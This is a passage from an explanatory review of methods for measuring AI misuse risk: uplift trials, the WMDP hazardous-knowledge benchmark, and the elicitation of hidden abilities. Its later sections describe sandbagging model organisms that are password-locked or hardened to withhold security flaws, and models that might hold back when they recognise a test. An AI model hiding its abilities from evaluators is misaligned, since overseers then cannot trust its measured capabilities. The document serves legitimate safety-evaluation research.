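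The standard remedies are to measure participants' skill with AI beforehand, balance the groups on it, and train everyone. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends balancing on this skill when assigning people, whereas Hong and colleagues balanced only on morning or afternoon sessions. Random assignment makes this omission a small concern for internal validity. The "transformed" rating makes more sense for external validity, because the public's skill with AI keeps changing, and balancing a 2025 sample can't show how people with the habits of 2027 would perform. One interviewee thought that a complete novice might show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use AI.

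Participants also knew which group they were in. They might have worked harder because they had AI, or because they lacked it and wanted to prove themselves, or they might have become discouraged. *Principles and Guidelines* lists each of these effects separately. In Boston, between the second week and the eighth, the controls became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Paskov and colleagues rate expectations as "transformed" because the standard remedy is to keep participants from knowing their group, and people who are talking to a chatbot know that they are. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes a placebo interface that looks the same but has the AI features disabled, but participants would still know whether they had AI help.

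This rating depends on which older field is used for comparison. The threat has changed form since drug trials, where a placebo can hide which group a participant is in, but it has hardly changed since the classroom experiments Campbell and Stanley had in mind, where pupils also knew they were being taught by a new method. Paskov and colleagues add that participants' expectations may not be a flaw if the question is what happens when real people get real access, since real users have expectations too. Expectations become a flaw when someone treats the result as a measurement of the model.

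### From recruited novices to attackers

The interaction of selection and treatment is a serious concern because the people of interest are attackers, and none took part. Half of the participants came from biological fields, and those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, where the general average is 100. In these respects they may have been more capable than many would-be attackers. But they had less at stake and only eight weeks. The trial gave them a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. It also denied them help from other people, which an attacker might have. Some of these differences would make the success rates too high and others too low, and it is unclear how any of them would change the effect of having AI.

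Prior training might change how much a model helps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for this in cell culture, the one core task with enough successes to analyze, and found no clear sign that experience changed the effect. Their estimate was of a slightly smaller benefit for people with more experience, but the interval was wide enough to include a larger one. Their participants all had so little experience that this was a comparison between novices and near-novices.

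The standard remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to repeat the study with the people who matter, but no ethics board would approve a trial with bioterrorists, even if some volunteered. Recruitment is therefore a threat that changes form, in the sense that the usual remedy fails. Paskov and colleagues rate it as only "intensified", meaning that the standard remedies largely work. The problem comes from studying misuse rather than from AI, since a trial of a chemistry manual would have it too.

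The choice of tasks limits what a trial can show, just as the choice of participants does. An attacker can choose among many routes, but a trial must pick one, and one interviewee noted that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks and left out the work of joining them into a single project. They advise against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly for these reasons and partly because better models and tools were already appearing when they published. Another trial would take months to set up, and its models would also be out of date by the time the results came out.

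Even a large effect in the laboratory would not imply an equally large increase in harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its forecasters to suppose that a future repetition of the trial found a fivefold uplift, and they associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

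## Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge: wording, shortcuts and leaked answers

A multiple-choice test doesn't require the laboratory, 153 volunteers and eight weeks that the Boston trial needed, and an evaluator can easily rerun it on other models. It tests only what the model knows. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a widely used test of this kind. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. A model's WMDP score depends on its hazardous knowledge, but also on the wording of the prompt, clues in the answer options, and whether the model saw the questions in training.

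### What WMDP contains and what a score means

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-option questions, of which 2,225 cover cybersecurity, 1,520 biology and 412 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of over $200,000, starting from the steps an attacker would have to take, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each question. Publishing a quiz on building weapons would be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it. The writers removed anything an expert flagged as sensitive.

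Li and colleagues score WMDP by showing the model a question with its options and comparing the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. The letter with the highest probability counts as its answer. Random guessing gives 25%. Yi-34B, an open model of the time, scored 76.3% on biology and 45.8% on cybersecurity.

Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but they note that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. These models answered questions about hazardous biology poorly from memory but well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A low score, which developers would like to rely on,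 is therefore weak evidence about a model that can search the internet, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model.

To check that WMDP is a fair proxy, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after training intended to remove their hazardous knowledge. This is useful evidence, but the withheld questions were written through the same process, so a shortcut that works on the public questions would probably work on them too.

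For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. They found that 53.4% of the articles introducing the benchmarks gave some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A more thorough check would use several tests. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends setting out how an ability should relate to other abilities before writing a test for it, then checking whether the scores fit. This is easier with models than with people, because a model can take any number of tests. For example, WMDP biology scores should correlate more strongly with scores on laboratory troubleshooting than with scores on law. But Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language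 model evaluations*, found that the standard statistical method for extracting abilities from many scores mostly recovers model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Unless the analysis accounts for size, two biology tests can therefore agree closely across models even if neither measures biology in particular.

### Changes of wording

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's score caused by the prompt's wording or format when the task stays the same. Early experiments found a lot of it. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) recounts one on 11 classification tasks, in which adding a space or a polite phrase could change a model's predictions and overall accuracy. Li and colleagues knew about the problem and used a standard set of prompts, which makes scores comparable but doesn't show what scores other prompts would have produced.

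Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the effect of prompt wording came from the scoring. They put the same questions to seven models using 12 prompt templates. For four small open models, they compared two ways of scoring multiple-choice answers. The first compares the probabilities of the options, much as WMDP does. In the second, another language model judges whether the written answer matches the correct one. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the first method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the second, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between the four models' rankings under different templates was 0.30 with the first method and 0.92 with the second.

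Their explanation is that different prompts lead a model to phrase the same answer differently, and a rigid scoring rule then marks some correct answers wrong. This resembles what Campbell and Stanley call instrumentation, because the measuring device works better with some wordings than with others. WMDP's scoring rule is also rigid, so a surprising WMDP score is worth checking against the model's written answers.

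A model's average score can be stable across wordings even when its answers to individual questions are not. Hua and colleagues had people grade Gemma-2's answers to 50 graduate-level science questions under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for only 52% of the questions. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain the disagreement. Gemma-2 answered some questions correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another, but the total score hardly changed. This instability is acceptable if an evaluator wants only an average, but not if the evaluator needs to know whether the model will supply a particular fact.

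Prompt wording seems to affect stronger models less. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), eight models that reason at length before answering took questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. One prompt was minimal, one described an expert and a method, and one demanded a single letter. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, the scores under every pair of prompts were equivalent to within two points, but scores this high leave little room for wording to make a difference. Ku could not establish equivalence for either of the two small models, which scored around 60%, though their differences were not significant. Turning off the reasoning phase had a larger effect than changing the prompt, lowering the strongest models' scores by up to 8 points. WMDP's scoring rule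 takes whichever letter the model favors immediately, which is much like testing it with the reasoning turned off.

This last effect belongs to elicitation rather than wording, but studies of wording sometimes mix the two. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), for instance, compares five prompts for reasoning questions. One adds three worked examples and another asks the model to think step by step, so a higher score with either may reflect the extra help rather than the change in wording.

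Wording effects persist in some larger and newer models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer options for four open models of 70 to 120 billion parameters and scored each option by its best paraphrase. English and Spanish scores moved closer together, which suggests that part of the original gap came from phrasing. Open-ended tasks have no fixed answer to limit the effect. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of originality in which models invent alien creatures, compared six wordings of its prompt. Across pairs of wordings, the median correlation between model rankings was 0.75, and the lowest was 0.58. Grades for free-form attack plans may also depend on how the prompt is worded.

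### Humanity's First Exam

The most recent large measurement of consistency is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer correctly on repeated tries and across a whole family, their average score fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

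That drop is not a measure of prompt sensitivity, because the variants in a family may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Random slips would also lower the stricter score even if wording made no difference. A model that fails 3% of its attempts at random gets four in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are less informative about text-only tests. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, which makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions.

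The same five models scored 100% when a single success within a family was enough. This lenient score is the relevant one for safety if an attacker can recognize a right answer, because they can keep asking until one appears. The strict score is relevant if the attacker must get twenty steps right and cannot check any of them.

### Right answers without the question

The answer options in WMDP's biology questions contain clues to the correct answer. In a version with 1,273 questions, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. When they hid the questions and showed three models only the options, the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice the rate expected from guessing. All three were right on 405 questions, compared with about 180 if their successes had been unrelated, so they were evidently using the same features of the options.

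O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and called the other 868 the robust version. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total leaves option-only scores of 27% to 34%, not far above chance. Another model might do better, because the removals depended on which questions these three got right. The table gives the accuracy of O'Brien and colleagues' own models on each part of the test.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable | 868 remaining |
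|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unfiltered text | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strongly filtered text | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weakly filtered text | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Strong filtering of biology from the training data removed about half of the model's advantage over chance on both the guessable questions and the rest. If the guessable questions tested only the ability to spot long answers, filtering should have affected them less. A virologist could probably also rule out some options without seeing the question. The robust version is less affected by guessing, but the questions it discards seem to have measured some knowledge too.

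A second version gives the model the question without the options, so it can't compare them. Evaluators then measure the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, correcting for length. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with the option "all of the above", which left 1,076. Their filtered models scored at about chance. But this method depends on the probability of a particular phrase, so it reduces the risk of shortcuts based on comparing options but makes the results more sensitive to wording.

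In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents containing deliberately false biology, and the models' scores on hazardous biology often rose. False documents should not teach correct facts, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exposure to biological vocabulary made the models better at exploiting clues. They also tested whether the filtered models scored poorly only because they were unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. Extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each, so unfamiliarity does not explain the gap between them.

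There is less evidence for cybersecurity. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 28 WMDP questions after an attempt to restore knowledge that training had removed from a model. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, and in one of the other seven. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from guessing the longest option, but the sample is very small.

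Shortcuts usually make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release it. They are a bigger problem when a developer claims that training has removed dangerous knowledge, because a model's score can fall when it gets worse at guessing, even if it still knows the facts.

### Questions in the training data

WMDP has been public since March 2024, so contamination is a risk for any model trained since then. Learning the same facts from biology papers is not contamination, since the test is meant to measure knowledge of those facts. Even a memorized answer may give the model one real fact, but contamination weakens the inference from the sampled questions to the rest of the field, because the model may know the sampled facts and few of the others.

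A model that had memorized WMDP might recognize the right option without seeing the question, which would look like a shortcut. O'Brien and colleagues gave three models only the options, and included Llama 3.3 because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out. Llama 3.3 scored highest of the three, so contamination is unlikely to explain the shortcuts.

Rewording the questions can also help show whether a model has memorized them. A model that remembers the original text should do worse on new wordings, whereas ordinary sensitivity to wording should raise the score about as often as it lowers it. A drop under one new wording could have either cause, but a drop under nearly every new wording suggests memorization.

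If a model would score *a* on unseen questions and has memorized the answers to a random share *m* of the test, it scores *a* + *m*(1 − *a*). A model that would have scored 50% and has memorized a fifth of the answers scores 60%. Researchers could use the 122 withheld questions to estimate *m* for WMDP. If the two sets were equally hard, a model that scored 80% on the public biology questions and 70% on the withheld ones would have memorized about a third of the public answers. Li and colleagues' two 2023 models give a baseline for this comparison because they scored about the same on both sets before the public one appeared.

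Ku's results allow a rough estimate of the effect of exposure to questions in training, for a different test. The law school test of April 2025 came out after all eight models' training data ended, but the models may have seen the other set of 1,037 questions in training. The six larger models averaged 97.4% on the new test and 97.2% on the other set. Any exposure made no visible difference, but scores this close to the maximum leave little room for one, and the two sets may differ in difficulty.

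Keeping the questions secret is the main protection against leaked answers. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them. Secrecy is harder to maintain when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send the questions there. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that runs private benchmarks in cryptographically secure environments, which could reduce the risk of a leak. None of these measures stops a model with internet access from finding the answers during the test.

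### A subject that can be reset

An experimenter cannot observe the same person both with and without a treatment, but an evaluator with a stored copy of a model can come close. The evaluator can ask the model a question in one wording, restore it to exactly the same state, and ask the question in another wording. The first attempt cannot affect the second, which rules out testing effects, multiple-treatment interference and maturation. Selection cannot affect the comparison either, because the same model receives every wording.

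Evaluators can therefore study the effect of wording in a true experiment. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) did this while testing whether pressure from a user makes five image-reading models abandon correct answers. It used four wordings for each of five pressure conditions and collected 7,134 judged answers. The spread between conditions was 2.1 times the spread between wordings of the same condition. With only one wording per condition, the researchers could not have separated the effect of pressure from the effect of the particular words they chose.

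There are three exceptions. A company can change a hosted model between one wording and the next, as it can during an uplift trial. Some systems also store notes about a user and consult them in later sessions, which could reintroduce the testing threat. And a model can read whatever came earlier in the same session. Ku avoided this by sending each question separately, even when several shared a reading passage. In longer conversations, carry-over varies by product. GPT-5 discards its earlier reasoning between turns, while Claude Opus 4 can carry all of it forward. Evaluators sometimes use carry-over deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, put 16 solved questions in the prompt to draw out more knowledge.

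### The best of twenty prompts

Evaluators can easily retest a model with different prompts, which makes regression to the mean easier to cause. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty prompts, each on a separate set of 100 questions, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the prompts are equally good and the model's true accuracy is 50%, each measured score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen prompt will score about 59% on average in the original test but 50% on new questions.

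Campbell and Stanley's formula for regression gives the same answer. The prompts here have the same true score, so the correlation between first and second scores is zero and the winner's whole 9-point lead disappears on the second test. If the prompts' true scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation would be 0.5, and the winner would lead the average by about 13 points on the first test and keep half of that lead on the second.

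Something like this happened in Ku's data. On the 77 questions of the new test, a small model based on Llama scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 other questions it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%. Anyone who chose the third prompt for its score on the 77 questions would have seen that score fall by about 7 points on the other 1,037.

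Evaluators can avoid inflating the best prompt's score by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Longer tests also reduce the error. With 868 questions for each prompt, the standard deviation is 1.7 points, and the best of twenty equally good prompts scores only about 3 points too high. The error can distort comparisons between models, even if overstating danger is the safer mistake. On a shorter test, a developer who tries twenty prompts on the new model and one on the old can see a rise of 9 points even if the two are equally capable. The error also exaggerates how far prompting can close an elicitation shortfall.

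### Wording effects in surveys

People are sensitive to wording too. Pollsters have long known that more people say a government should "not allow" something than say it should "forbid" it. They measure such effects with a split ballot, giving random halves of a sample different versions of a question. People can also be inconsistent when the wording stays the same. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers repeated questions that participants had answered wrongly earlier in the session and found only moderate consistency between the two answers.

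People are therefore also sensitive to how a question is presented, though some forms of prompt sensitivity in models look strange by human standards. The familiar survey effects mostly concern opinions, and a student who knows the answer to a science question seldom gets it wrong because the options are numbered instead of lettered. Bean and colleagues note that human exams are unlikely to repeat a question in several phrasings, and recommend that tests for models do this.

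The threat from wording also applies to claims about how well a model usually does. Split ballots work better on models than on people, because the same model can be given every wording. The threat changes form when the claim is that a model cannot do something. That claim depends on how the model performs with the best wording anyone could find, and averaging over a sample of wordings does not estimate this, however carefully the sample is chosen.

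## Experiments on models whose hidden abilities are known in advance

Poor wording is only one source of an elicitation shortfall, the gap between the score evaluators obtained and the best they could have obtained. Write S(*p*) for the model's true average score under a procedure *p*, meaning one combination of prompt, scaffold, token budget and fine-tuning. If the evaluators used procedure *p*₀, the shortfall for a budget *B* of money, time and skill is

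shortfall(*B*) = [highest S(*p*) among all procedures that cost at most *B*] − S(*p*₀)

The shortfall cannot be negative if the evaluators' own procedure fits within the budget, because that procedure is one of the candidates for the highest score. Sampling error can still make a measured shortfall slightly negative. A larger budget cannot reduce the shortfall, since it allows every procedure that a smaller one does. Nobody can observe the shortfall of an ordinary model, because nobody can try every procedure. Finding a better procedure shows only that the shortfall was at least as large as the improvement. For example, the Project Naptime scaffold showed that GPT-4 Turbo's shortfall on buffer overflows had been at least 66 points for any budget large enough to run the scaffold.

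When the worry is misuse, the effort evaluators need to put into testing a model depends on the attackers' resources. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of 100 full-time contractors representing lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. No team can represent all machine-learning researchers, so a developer has to repeat the tests as research methods improve. Comparing the skills of evaluators and attackers does not help if the model holds back during the test and performs better in use.

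Researchers have therefore built models with a hidden ability of known size, so they can measure how much of it each method recovers. They call these "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology.

### Password-locked models

The best-known model organisms come from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the ability itself. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. A capability the model possesses is hidden from evaluators who do not know a prompt that brings it out.

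Greenblatt's team trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password shows how much ability is there, and the score without it is what an uninformed evaluator would see. The success of a method is then a simple fraction:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

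The main experiments tested models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice exam questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorize.

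Some kinds of demonstrations failed to restore the models' full ability, however many the team used. Models trained on reference explanations of coding mistakes never matched their score with the password. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often scored well below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the newer model could do things that the older one could not, this method might have missed some of them.

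The team also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. This requires a way to recognize good answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution for training to strengthen. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could face both problems at once if no human can demonstrate the task well and the model seldom succeeds at it by chance.

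### Harder locks and other methods

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it answers. Steering failed to recover the hidden ability, but prompting recovered it on multiple-choice questions. For code generation, the team built a model that resisted prompting. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues note in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that this model did not resist fine-tuning.

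Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, explain why steering often fails and describe a variant that works. Their method sets part of the model's internal activity near the level it has when the model answers honestly. It recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance across eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning, without changing any weights. Accuracy in these models stays low until the internal activity gets close to the honest level, and then it rises. Evaluators who judge their progress by whether more effort is still raising the score could therefore be misled, because a method can be most of the way to breaking this kind of lock and show no improvement.

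In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation under more adversarial conditions. The team, led from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, split into two groups. One trained five models, two of which hid abilities, and the other had to find out which. Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the tested task fully recovered the hidden performance of both models. The second group ran out of time to try this on one of them and learned only afterwards that it worked.

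Training on demonstrations of other tasks helped with only one of the two models. A model called Cedar hid abilities on many tasks, and training it on one usually improved its scores on the others. A model called Oak hid its ability only on a set of hacking exercises, and training it on other tasks did not improve its score on them. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one locked subject unlocked others, even those with a different password, but training on a subject they had never locked was not very effective. Evaluators may therefore need demonstrations of the dangerous task itself or of another task on which the model is underperforming, and they cannot know in advance which other tasks qualify.

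The model whose hidden ability has been hardest to elicit so far comes from Finke and colleagues, who trained it to find security flaws in code but withhold the ones that a weaker reviewer would miss. They also checked that the model had not lost the skill. It still named the flaws in its private reasoning about as often as the unaltered model did, even when it left them out of its answer. Without a check like this, a failure to elicit an ability can't be used to judge the method, because the model may no longer have the ability. The table shows the share of hard flaws that three of their models reported.

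| Model | Plain request | Ten rounds of prompting | Training on unrelated conversations | Brief training on a weaker model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 71.2% | 76.5% | 32.0% | 23.5% |
| Password-locked | 0.7% | 39.2% | 31.4% | 61.4% |
| Hardened | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 7.8% |

The third column of results shows that the share recovered can be misleading. Training on unrelated conversations raised the password-locked model's score to 31.4%, which is 44% of the way to the unaltered model's original score. But the same training lowered the unaltered model's score to 32.0%. Measured against that lower score, the method recovered 98% of the remaining performance. The test set has only 51 hard flaws, so differences of a few points mean little, but the difference between 44% and 98% is much larger than that.

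The hardened model's resistance also weakened after eight times as much training on unrelated conversations. It then reported 40% of the hard flaws, but further training made its output incoherent. Finke and colleagues knew which methods they would later use against the model when they trained it, and they expect that stronger methods might succeed.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

One demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Either the password did not bring out everything Oak could do, or the demonstration taught it something. Ordinary models with no hidden abilities also improved, by 10 points in two cases. In tic-tac-toe, most of the models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves it had seen.

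The main objection to fine-tuning as a method of elicitation is that if training can teach a skill, a high score afterwards does not show that the model had the skill before. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) disagrees, arguing that a small amount of fine-tuning teaches a model only to set out reasoning it could already do, and that no later training can elicit an ability the model never acquired in its original training on text. The tic-tac-toe result seems to count against a general version of this view, since the models apparently learned a winning sequence from the demonstration. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats the question as one of probability. It counts a task as within a model's capability if the chance of success within a fixed computing budget is above some minimum, and as out of reach if the chance is practically zero. Whether training has added a new skill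 or strengthened an old one then depends partly on where the minimum is set.

Another reply is to measure how much information the training supplied. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for this. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising it finds the correct answer, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that answer. In base 2, an answer with probability 1/2 costs one bit and an answer with probability 1/4 costs two. After training, they measure the average surprise on new examples. The excess description length, or EDL, is the total difference:

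EDL = Σ (surprise at training answer *i*, before training on it − average surprise at new answers after training)

Suppose a model's surprise starts at 2 bits per answer and ends at 0.2 after 100 examples. If it falls to 0.2 after the first three examples, the EDL is 3 × (2 − 0.2) = 5.4 bits. If it falls steadily over all 100, the EDL is about 90 bits. The model ends with the same performance in both cases, but in the first it needed so little information that it probably had most of the skill already.

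Donoway and colleagues also report that the EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows when training reveals a skill, but may rise at first when training teaches one, because early examples make later ones more useful. To test their explanation, they taught a model a related skill beforehand, such as multiplication. This cut the information it later needed by a factor of 10 to 100 and made the learning look like elicitation. When they shuffled the answers at random, the EDL fell almost to zero, as expected when there is nothing to learn. *Bits That Count* reports that, across several model families and tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension, revealing a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level.

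*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* also found that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half the gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that adjusting thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred 32-bit numbers can store at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. It seems unlikely that a model could learn a complicated skill from so little information unless it already had most of that skill.

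These measurements make it credible that fine-tuning often reveals existing abilities more than it teaches new ones, but they don't establish whether it did so in a particular case. The EDL depends on the training method, so an evaluator has to use the same method when comparing models. Learning the expected answer format can also produce a quick early improvement unrelated to the skill being tested. Donoway and colleagues have so far worked out the theory only for learning from demonstrations, not for reinforcement learning.

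Training a model on the tested task may teach it the skill. Evaluators can try to avoid this by training on different tasks, but that may leave a hidden ability hidden. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer that has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms only on a task in the second group, such as colluding with other models, the training will not correct the underperformance. Oak, a model built to hide one ability, showed the same problem, since training on other tasks failed to recover that ability.

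Fine-tuning may teach a model an ability it lacked, but this matters less when the claim is that the model cannot do something. Teaching can only make the model look more capable, so a score that stays below the threshold after fine-tuning still supports the claim. The objection matters even less when attackers have the weights, because they can teach the model too. However, a low score after fine-tuning can mislead if the training was poor. For example, a model trained to imitate people might give up a strategy that suits it better. Redwood Research notes that AI agents in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did.

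### Whether built models resemble natural ones

Researchers build models with hidden abilities because natural cases are scarce. Greenblatt and colleagues mention one from 2022, in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. This happened without a password and without anyone intending to hide an ability.

The locked models differ from such a case in ways that probably make them easier to unlock. Their lock can be a simple rule, whereas a natural model's performance may depend on its context in complicated ways. Their trainers usually improved the hidden skill first, so it may be easier to elicit than an ability the model picked up incidentally. When a locked model imitates a weaker one that was itself taught the task, it still produces some correct answers for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about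 their own success with single demonstrations.

There is a little evidence on how much this matters. In a toy experiment with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models that learned the lock from the beginning of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned it at the end, though still not many. Le and colleagues found that underperformance induced by prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left different traces inside the model. Their method still worked on some models that learned to underperform through reinforcement learning, but a method tuned to one kind of concealment might miss another.

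A method that fails on an ordinary password-locked model is therefore probably too weak to trust, while success on one is only modest evidence that the method would work on a natural case. The hardened model has the opposite bias because it was trained to resist known elicitation methods. Such resistance is unlikely to arise by accident, though a dishonest developer might train a model to have it. Natural cases may not fall between these two. A model that holds back because it recognizes a test, for example, might behave like neither.

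### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI would have learned little about misuse from testing only the released version, because users can retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity before its release. They did not release the resulting versions.

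Unusually, the study states its budget. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its own reinforcement-learning methods, first to stop the model from refusing and then to improve its performance in each field. It then tested whether the retrained model reached the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with creating known threats.

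In biology, the training raised several scores substantially. On one test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained one scored above the experts' average of about 20%. But the retrained model beat OpenAI's o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point, and o3 was below the High level. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, the two models scored about the same on average.

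Cybersecurity scores improved much less. The original model had not refused any of these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and the gain on professional-level hacking exercises was within the margin of error. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Several other methods each added no more than four points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

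This is much better evidence of inability than a test of the released model would have been, because the evaluators spent more than most attackers could and had better tools. But it applies only to a particular budget in mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data covered only some of the relevant skills and that their scaffolds were simple. Most of the cybersecurity failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches. Better scaffolds might reduce these failures, and people who downloaded the weights can keep trying new ones indefinitely.

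### Five percent, fifty times

An attacker may succeed by trying again, without a better method. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a model with a 5% chance per attempt, this is about 40% over ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10) and 92% over fifty (1 − 0.95^50). The score from one attempt therefore understates the chance of success by 35 percentage points for an attacker with ten attempts and by 87 points for one with fifty. Longer attempts with a larger token budget can also raise scores in cyber tests.

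A run of failures is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than it seems. If a model fails a task twenty times in a row, the result is still consistent, at the usual 5% level, with a success rate as high as 13.9% per attempt, because 0.861^20 is about 0.05. At that rate, the model would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts.

The calculation holds only if the attacker can recognize success. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows when they have gained access, but someone following laboratory instructions may need weeks to find out whether an attempt worked. If they can't tell which of fifty sets of instructions is correct, they are not much better off than with one.

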